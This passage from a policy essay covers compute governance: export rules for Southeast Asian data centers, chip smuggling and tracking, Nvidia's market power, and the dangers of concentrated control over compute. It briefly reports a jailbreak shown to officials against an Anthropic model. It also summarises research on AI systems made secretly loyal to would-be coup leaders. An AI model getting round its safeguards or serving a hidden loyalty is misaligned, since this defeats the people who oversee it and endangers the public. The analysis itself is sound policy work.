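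Lenders already seem to be considering this risk. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, says projects could struggle to get funding if they depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules. A local provider with no Chinese customers would avoid the first problem but still need a country licence for its chips.

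The effect on the owners of data-center buildings is less certain. Garcia Herrero calculates that 84% of Southeast Asia's data-center capacity is in *colocation*, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own computers. An owner might replace a Chinese tenant with Microsoft or Google and lose little, but a local neocloud that wanted to install chips in the same building would be at a disadvantage. Garcia Herrero suggests watching whether American hyperscalers take over the space Chinese tenants leave.

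If they do, American export policy will strengthen some of the companies whose power British and European authorities are trying to reduce, and Malaysian customers will have fewer providers to choose from. The effect would be regional, since a provider in Japan or Germany does not need one of the new country licences. But Southeast Asia is growing quickly, and American companies with early access to chips could gain customers who later find it expensive to switch.

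The main objection to the exemption is that a provider's nationality is a poor measure of how well it complies. A careful Singapore provider needs a licence that a careless American one does not need. TD Bank had weak controls for years despite close American supervision. Chinese institutions could also reach AWS through intermediaries, so American ownership of the chips does not ensure that the provider knows its customers.

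The exemption could also give more chips to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose interests in AI development give them less reason to monitor developers honestly. A local provider without such interests might better monitor an American developer's training run, even though the bureau sees a greater risk that its chips will be diverted to China. The export rule and a safety rule could therefore favour different providers.

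The bureau could reduce this bias by exempting companies that pass an inspection, wherever they are based. In 2024 it created a similar programme to approve foreign data centers in advance. Inspections would take time and might still favour companies with large compliance departments. But a local provider could at least work towards passing one, whereas it cannot easily become a subsidiary of an American company.

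### Cooperation from other governments

The bureau has limited power to inspect data centers in Malaysia or Singapore, so the November rule also puts pressure on those countries' governments. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status under American export controls.

Malaysia has said that its data centers must comply with the US chip rules, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and the six other companies, the Malaysian trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data-center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide services to them. According to Mustaffa, Malaysia has 117 data centers, and this one notice was meant to close all of them to the seven companies.

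Such a notice keeps a customer refused by one provider from trying the next, without requiring operators to exchange information about their customers. The American list also includes Megaspeed's owner and several affiliates, which makes it harder for Megaspeed to return under another company's name. But a notice reaches only the operators in one country and works only after someone has identified the customer.

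Singapore has been less specific. The day after the bureau announced the rule, a government spokesperson said that Singapore does not "condone" companies that use their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed together with the United States.

Cooperation is expensive for these countries. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rules. This anonymous industry source may be exaggerating, but governments have a clear reason to apply the rules no more strictly than Washington demands.

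The legal force of the blacklisting is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made products containing American technology. This could matter because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The bureau rejects McGuire's reading and says that existing rules already cover AI chips wherever they are made.

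The November rule may also change before it has much effect on existing rentals. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero expects its future to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January. Both dates fall before the 17 February deadline for data centers that already serve Chinese companies.

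## Tracking the chips themselves

The November rule relies on hundreds of data centers to identify their customers. The chips in those data centers come from only a few designers, most of which use the same manufacturer. If governments could track every chip from the factory onwards, the number of cloud companies might matter much less. *Chip tracking* means recording or technically verifying who holds AI chips and where they are.

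### How many chips go missing

American officials lose track of many chips after the first sale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all were as fast as an H100, they could carry out about ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, although they probably belong to many different buyers.

The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice the detected number at 50% and ten times at 90%.

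A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes into China, including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which an Indian pharmaceutical company passed more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia. Identity checks by cloud companies would not have caught that deal, because no cloud company took part.

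Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

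Huang also denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. These denials concern what Nvidia believed, and a company that never looked into where its chips went could truthfully say the same. The number of chips that reached China is still an open question after the hearing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

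### A record for every chip

Sastry and colleagues included an international registry of AI chips among their proposals. Such a registry could work much like a national register of cars:

1. When a new chip passes its tests, the designer gives it a unique number and opens an entry. Chips that fail also get an entry, so that nobody can sell a working chip as factory scrap.
2. The server manufacturer records which chips it put into which machine.
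3. At each sale, the seller and the buyer both report the chips' numbers. If a distributor reports selling 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 900, somebody has to explain the other 100.
4. The owner reports which building the chips are in, and reports again before moving them.
5. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, a repair shop or recycler confirms that it has received or destroyed it.

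The last step would produce many entries. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would have about 60,000 such faults a year. Even if only some of these faults required a new chip, a smuggler could hide a few thousand working chips among the broken ones unless somebody checked what happened to the replaced chips.

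The registry would also depend on honest reports. If the buyer is a front company, the buyer's and the seller's reports can match even as the chips are shipped to Shenzhen. After several resales, the original seller may no longer know who has the chips, and the latest owner may have no dealings with the regulator. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it is resold. This body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

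For overseeing training runs, the most useful thing a registry could produce is a list of every company with enough chips for a large run. A government checking a developer's accounts would then know which cloud companies to ask, including any the developer had left out.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signals

A registry lists the address where a chip should be. To check that the chip is there, a trusted server can send it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

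Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go both ways, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within three milliseconds is therefore within 300 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would assume the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster, in case someone used a radio link.

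An owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, therefore describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, although much less precise. Slow network equipment makes a chip look farther away than it is, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

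CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centers from each other, or even central Singapore from Johor Bahru, across the Malaysian border. A skilled smuggler could also try to copy a chip's secret key to a device that stays in the permitted place.

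Many chips will fail to respond for harmless reasons, because they are broken, in storage or switched off. If 1% of a million chips didn't respond, the regulator would have 10,000 chips to follow up on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has very limited resources. The bureau would therefore have to concentrate on chips that hadn't responded for a long time and on large groups of chips that stopped responding at the same time.

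CSET's researchers compared signal checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks in any scenario. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results, since an inspector can see whether a chip that didn't respond is in its rack.

Neither method shows what a chip is computing, and a signal check doesn't show who is using it. If ByteDance rents chips in Johor, a signal check places them in Johor, whether or not the data center has the licence it needs. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection using the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can help enforce a ban on moving chips, but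 when chips are rented, the regulator still needs the cloud company to identify its customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would require security mechanisms in advanced chips before export and oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip.

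The bill's effect will depend heavily on what the department chooses. It could choose signal checks, but it could also settle for periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. An owner who knows the date of a visit has time to move the evidence.

By mid-November 2026, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued against adding provisions that would harm the chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Supporters say the government has to trust that chips go where the exporter says. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) calls for making verification a core part of export controls. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has a commercial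 interest in the bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

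Privacy is a more lasting objection to chip tracking than feasibility. A tracking system would collect the number and location of each company's chips, information that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial information and threats to personal privacy among the risks of compute governance, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. Under that principle, a government could track 50,000 chips in a data center but not the graphics card in someone's home.

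Foreign buyers may also fear that an American agency able to locate their chips could one day switch them off. Signal checks do not require a remote off switch, and in August 2025 Nvidia publicly argued against building one into its chips. But a few days earlier, the Chinese government had summoned the company over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, so technical assurances may not be enough to keep customers.

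### Nvidia's own tracking software

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software relies on server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

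Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Voltgrid News reports that the signed messages Fleet Intelligence relies on work only with Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

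The requirement also leaves out the hyperscalers and American neoclouds. Small foreign providers would have to prove where their chips are, while Microsoft would not. The November rule similarly exempts American companies. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, so the burden on small providers should be mainly staff time.

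The Information reports that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia could then combine the customer lists of hundreds of providers, which no government can currently do.

### Five owners or five hundred

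Suppose a million chips belong either to five companies with four data centers each or to 500 companies with one small data center each. The regulator wants a 95% chance of noticing if 500 chips are missing from a site. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry and look for them in the racks.

| | 5 owners | 500 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per owner | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips for signal checks | 1 million | 1 million |
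| Sites to visit | 20 | 500 |
| Chips to examine per site | about 300 | 11 |
| Chips to examine in total | about 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Bankruptcies, if 4% of owners fail each year | one every five years | 20 a year |

To detect 500 missing chips at any one site, inspectors would examine about as many chips in total across 25 small sites as at one large site, because 500 chips are 1% of the large site but a quarter of a small one. They would, however, have to make 25 times as many trips. Signal checks cost about the same in both cases, which makes them especially attractive in a market with many small owners.

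A small theft at one site would be harder to notice, but small thefts across many sites would not be. If each of the 500 owners had lost 20 chips, inspectors who examined only 11 chips at each site would still find chips missing at about 50 sites. A smuggler who wanted the 43,000 chips for a frontier training run would have to take every chip from more than 21 small owners, or about a fifth of the chips from one large owner.

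Resale makes chips harder to track when many companies own them. A hyperscaler can keep its older chips and switch them from training models to running them, but a small provider may have to sell its older chips to pay for new ones, and each sale adds a buyer to check. A registry has to record locations as well as owners, because a hyperscaler can also move chips between its own sites, including to another country, without selling them.

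Bankruptcy is the hardest case for the registry. The staff who kept the records may leave, and if the power goes off, the chips will stop responding to signals just as creditors are looking for buyers. Neoclouds also use their chips as collateral. In 2023, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. If such a borrower fails, its chips may pass to an investment fund that has never run a data center.

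If owners in both markets failed at the same rate, an average of 40,000 chips a year would go through bankruptcy in each. In the market with many small owners, the regulator would have to deal with 20 small cases every year instead of one very large case every five years. The real failure rate among small owners could well be higher, because many newcomers to the cloud market may struggle to make a profit.

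It would help if the official running the bankrupt company took over its duty to report, and if the court allowed sales only to buyers in the registry. Lenders would have their own reasons to cooperate, since they cannot sell collateral that has disappeared abroad. A regulator could require them to check the chips' numbers and locations when they make the loan and at regular intervals afterwards.

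### Nvidia's market power

If governments rely on Nvidia to keep track of chips, they have a reason to want it to stay dominant, just as they would with a few large cloud companies. Competition authorities have a reason to limit that dominance. French officials reportedly searched Nvidia's local offices in 2023, and the US Justice Department reportedly began examining the company in 2024. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in several countries have asked how it allocates scarce chips.

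The demand for neoclouds' customer lists shows how closely compute governance and competition policy are linked. The lists can help Nvidia notice front companies, but they can also help it decide which neoclouds grow, and Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and OpenAI. A neocloud that loses its chip allocation may not be able to tell whether Nvidia suspected its customers of smuggling or preferred a provider in which Nvidia owned shares.

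A competition authority might respond by forbidding Nvidia from asking neoclouds for their customer lists. That would protect the neoclouds but remove a useful check on their customers. It would be better for neoclouds to send the lists to an independent body that told Nvidia only whether a sale could go ahead. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same body could hold the customer lists, although Nvidia would still need to know how much capacity each neocloud wanted.

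Nvidia also has a reason to overlook doubtful buyers, since it earns money on every chip it sells. The government depended on Nvidia's sales records when it investigated Megaspeed. Because chip supply is concentrated, those records were easy to find, but officials had no second supplier's records to compare them with.

### More designers and one manufacturer

Large customers are already reducing their dependence on Nvidia. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. Amazon also designs AI chips. A tracking system that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss a growing share of the world's compute and give smugglers a reason to buy from Nvidia's competitors.

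The Chip Security Act would avoid this problem because it covers chips based on their export classification, whoever designed them. Each designer would still have to build a secure key into its chips, and a smuggler could look for the design with the weakest protection. But there are perhaps half a dozen designers to inspect, and they could agree on a common format for chip numbers without discussing prices or output.

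TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for all four companies, so it could check the start of the registry by comparing the number of chips it made for each designer with the number the designer entered. Counting silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, would be too imprecise. If TSMC made wafers for five million chips and the share of working chips was uncertain by one percentage point, 50,000 chips could go missing unnoticed, more than enough for a frontier training run. The count has to come after the final test, when each working chip has its own number.

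Even a chip manufacturer with almost no competitors and strong reasons to obey American law can fail to identify who is behind an order. In 2024, engineers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made matching chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo, and stopped shipments to it. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. By some estimates, more than two million such chips reached Huawei.

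As long as all chip designers depend on TSMC, having more of them would weaken tracking only slightly, so competition authorities need not protect Nvidia's dominance for the sake of the registry. Having more manufacturers would weaken it more, especially if they were in countries that refused to take part. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, already makes AI chips for Huawei. If those chips improve, Chinese developers will have less need to smuggle Nvidia's, and an American registry will cover less of the computing power it is meant to track.

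## The power of a few cloud companies to refuse service

Identity checks, training reports and chip registries would help a government stop a dangerous AI developer, but they would work just as well against a harmless developer that somebody powerful wanted to stop. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so they, and any government that can give them orders, already have a lot of influence over who may build and use AI. Keeping the cloud market concentrated for the sake of oversight would also preserve that influence.

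### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency. The unit had used Azure to collect, replay and analyze phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit turned to Microsoft because it thought its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls.

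| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Microsoft announces that two reviews have found no breach of its terms by the Israeli defence ministry |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian and two partner publications describe the phone-call archive |
| Early August 2025 | Unit 8200 reportedly moves the recordings out of the Netherlands |
| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft announces a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling |
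| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft announces that it has disabled the services |
| June 2026 | Microsoft publishes its final report |

Journalists triggered the decision. Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military after employees and the public complained. Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, with help from an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later, the Guardian's sources supplied details that those reviews had missed.

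In the second review, Covington's lawyers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employee messages, without opening any of the customer's files. These records confirmed parts of the Guardian's account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

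A provider's records can therefore help confirm an accusation even if they would not have prompted one. Microsoft knew how much storage the ministry was paying for, but a bill for 8,000 terabytes of phone calls looks much like a bill for the same amount of any other data. An AI safety rule based on the amount of compute would be easier to apply, because bills show chip-hours.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions but continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. A spokesperson for campaigners against the contract told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company had disabled only "a small subset of services" and left most of the contract intact. This precision is encouraging for oversight, because a provider that can switch off one unit's subscriptions doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a whole government.

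### Who reviewed the decision

Microsoft wrote the rule, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and heard the customer's objections. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. Covington was an outside firm, but Microsoft selected it and published only a short account of its findings. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded had no formal role in the process.

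Pressure from employees and investors limited Microsoft's discretion, as did the servers' location in the European Union. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the British human-rights institute IHRB, describes the resulting exposure to European law as a risk that alarmed the company. The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary later left, and Microsoft France took over its management. But no regulator ordered the cut-off, and Microsoft might have decided differently if the recordings had been in a country with weaker privacy law.

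The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the inquiry had ended. By then, Microsoft had promised to improve its checks on national-security contracts before signing them, and had given employees a new way to report concerns, anonymously if they wished. These changes may help the company notice misuse earlier, but a customer still has no one outside Microsoft to appeal to except a court, which would mainly consider whether the company had kept to its contract.

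The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* treats the decision as a warning that a foreign company can disable part of a country's defences. Berger accepts that danger but also sees a benefit, since courts and government agencies often defer to the military in wartime and a cloud company may be the only outsider able to stop an abusive surveillance programme. He wants lawmakers to consider how companies should use this power. He also asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to surveillance and not just to hosting it, should worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel or Windows.

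### Where the customer could go

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings within days of the Guardian's first article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources told the newspaper the unit planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. According to CBS News, neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability, though they had a reason to play down the damage.

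Moving 8,000 terabytes of data is not especially difficult. It takes about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. At 9 cents a gigabyte, it would cost $720,000, which is too little to deter an army or a frontier developer.

Amazon and Google had a separate cloud contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending the government's access, even if the government breaches their ordinary terms of service. If so, a large enough customer can get a provider to give up its right to refuse service. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has asked both companies to commission and publish an independent human-rights assessment of the contract.

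A developer in the middle of a training run would find it harder to leave, because it would need tens of thousands of available chips as well as disk space. But the delay in enforcement would matter more. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement, long enough for a developer with 43,000 H100s to complete more than half of a 10^26 FLOP run. Microsoft showed that a provider can enforce its rules against a powerful customer, but also that enforcement can come too late if the provider waits for a newspaper to report a violation.

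### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone.

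The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that involved asking Fable 5 to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in calling the problem small. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

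The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department needed only one letter to Anthropic and no help from any cloud company. Anthropic rents chips from several providers, but the letter would have worked however many it used, so a more competitive cloud market would not have protected Anthropic's customers.

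The order was much blunter than Microsoft's. Anthropic probably could not tell quickly which of its users were foreign, so Americans lost access as well. Better identity checks would have allowed it to keep serving Americans, but they would also have made the order less disruptive and so easier for a government to use again.

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic's two models |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The cloud company | The Commerce Department |
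| Basis | The company's terms of service | Export-control law |
| Who lost access | One military unit, to certain services | Every user of the two models |
| Reasons given | A short public summary of the evidence | No specific details in the order |
| Who heard objections | Microsoft | The Commerce Department |
| Duration | No announced end | 18 days |

Anthropic could not easily have gone to court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. An 18-day suspension would also probably have ended before a judge ruled.

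### Licensing without a licensing law

Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier model testing that he presented as voluntary. In late June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the administration was in practice deciding in advance which models companies could release. Besides the action against Anthropic, it cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently went to only a small group of American companies at first, at the government's request.

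The administration reportedly finished the details of its framework in early August and chose not to publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether participating developers could share their models with other governments. A developer can't easily show that officials have treated it worse than a rival if neither the public nor a court can see the standard.

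Suspicion of favouritism is plausible. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for almost a year, since the company insisted on limits on military use of Claude. The article suggests that officials wanted to punish the company more than they feared the model. That motive is unproven, and the treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. But a secret procedure makes it hard for honest officials to disprove the accusation.

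Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider pattern in which the administration governs through broad discretion instead of ordinary rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries about what a government could demand in return for approval. A developer earns nothing from a finished model until the model can be released, so it has a strong reason to accept conditions unrelated to safety.

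A government could also use cloud companies' power to refuse service. If every provider had to refuse developers that lacked official approval, as in the "enforcer" role that Heim and colleagues propose, officials could stop a model before it was trained. The proposal is meant to give officials this power, which is also why its opponents say they distrust it.

### Who might abuse control over compute

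Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but include the concentration of power among its risks, since an official with bad motives can cut people off from chips as effectively as one with good motives. They therefore recommend strict controls on compute only where the danger is too serious for a government to wait until harm has occurred.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to seize a country illegally have always needed help from many soldiers and officials, and sometimes too many have refused for the attempt to succeed. AI systems that could do the same work would remove the need for their help. Leaders might make these systems loyal to themselves, openly or in secret, or have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

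Control over compute matters most for exclusive access to advanced AI, because a group that decides which developers get chips can keep everyone else's AI weaker than its own. Davidson and colleagues advise governments against putting all frontier development into one centralised project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Their scenario requires AI that can replace much of an army and a civil service, so today's cloud market is only indirect evidence for or against it.

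A cloud company can also refuse, and Microsoft did something like this when it stopped hosting the phone-call archive. But one company's refusal does little if the customer can switch to another provider. Having many providers makes it harder both for a government to silence a critic and for a conscientious company to stop a government.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins surveyed where the large cloud companies had placed their AI chips. They called countries that host chips suited to training advanced models the "Compute North", those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". A government can inspect or shut down a data center on its own territory, so countries in the North could govern the training of models, while those in the Desert have to rely on decisions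 made elsewhere.

A country has only partial control over the data centers on its territory. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) also considers where the cloud company and the designer of its chips are based. The cloud company's home government can give it orders, and the chip designer's government can block new supplies. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, although India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

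For countries in the Compute South and the Compute Desert, American-led compute governance may therefore look more like foreign control than safety policy. They would have to follow rules they did not help write, and if an American cloud company refused to serve a local company, the local company might have to appeal in an American court.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who are more concerned with the market, argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, because training one costs a great deal and serving an extra customer costs little. The $188 million of compute for a 10^26 FLOP run comes to $188 per customer for a developer with a million customers but under $2 for one with a hundred million, so the largest developer can undercut the others.

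Companies of that size can also influence their regulators. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The risk is particularly high in AI because regulators may have to learn about the technology from the companies. A captured regulator could cite safety to refuse licences to newcomers, which would benefit the incumbents. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and other regulators to set standards for quality and safety. They expect strong competition among models behind the frontier, so they worry mainly about monopoly among the few developers at the frontier.

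### Limits on the power to refuse

Supporters of compute governance answer that the law can limit who may refuse a customer and why. A high compute threshold is the simplest limit. If the duty to refuse unlicensed developers applied only above 10^26 FLOP, officials would gain no new power over a university or newspaper using ordinary cloud services.

That protection depends on the threshold staying high. The US remote-access rule starts at about 758 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, and more efficient training gives safety regulators a good reason to lower their own thresholds too. A legal threshold also doesn't limit a provider's private terms of service, which apply to every customer and allowed Microsoft to cut off Unit 8200 without an AI law.

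Written reasons and a quick appeal would address what happened to Anthropic. Renting 43,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $2.1 million a day, so an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's would waste about $37 million if the developer still had to pay for the chips. A court that took a year to decide would be of little use. A regulator could order a short suspension in an emergency, but would have to justify it to a judge within days or let it lapse.

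American law already has such a procedure for censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that it could ban the film. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. These protections would be a small burden on the government when its evidence was good. They would be more awkward to apply when the evidence was secret, and the judge might then have to see it in private.

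Independent audits would help with private refusals. Microsoft's first reviews missed the archive, and the public has only Microsoft's description of the second review. An auditor who reported to a regulator could compare how a provider treated similar customers, including customers of its own AI business. Without such comparisons, a company could report a rival's violations, ignore its partner's, and defend each decision separately.

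Privacy-preserving checks, such as proofs from the sealed areas in some newer chips, would limit what a provider learns about a customer, leaving it less information to misuse. But these checks work only for questions with a technical answer, so they cannot establish whether an archive of phone calls is lawful intelligence or mass surveillance.

Sastry and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The same idea could apply to shutting down a customer's access. Suppose a single authority has a 10% chance of ordering an unjustified shutdown and a 10% chance of failing to order a justified one. If five independent authorities vote and three have to agree, both risks fall to about 0.9%. If all five have to agree, an unjustified shutdown becomes almost impossible, but they would fail to order a justified one 41% of the time.

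The majority rule works so well in this example because the authorities make their mistakes independently. Five agencies whose heads all serve the same president would offer much less protection. Authorities from several countries would be more independent, but they would probably be slower, and a government may not want foreigners voting on what its developers can train.

### Whether more providers would disperse the power

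Competition policy can instead give a refused customer other providers to try. Suppose each capable provider has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a given customer. If the providers decide independently, a second or third will usually accept. But there may also be, say, a 2% chance that all of them refuse at once for a shared reason, such as an order from the same government.

| Capable providers | Chance that all refuse, if they share nothing | Chance that all refuse, with a 2% shared risk |
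|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
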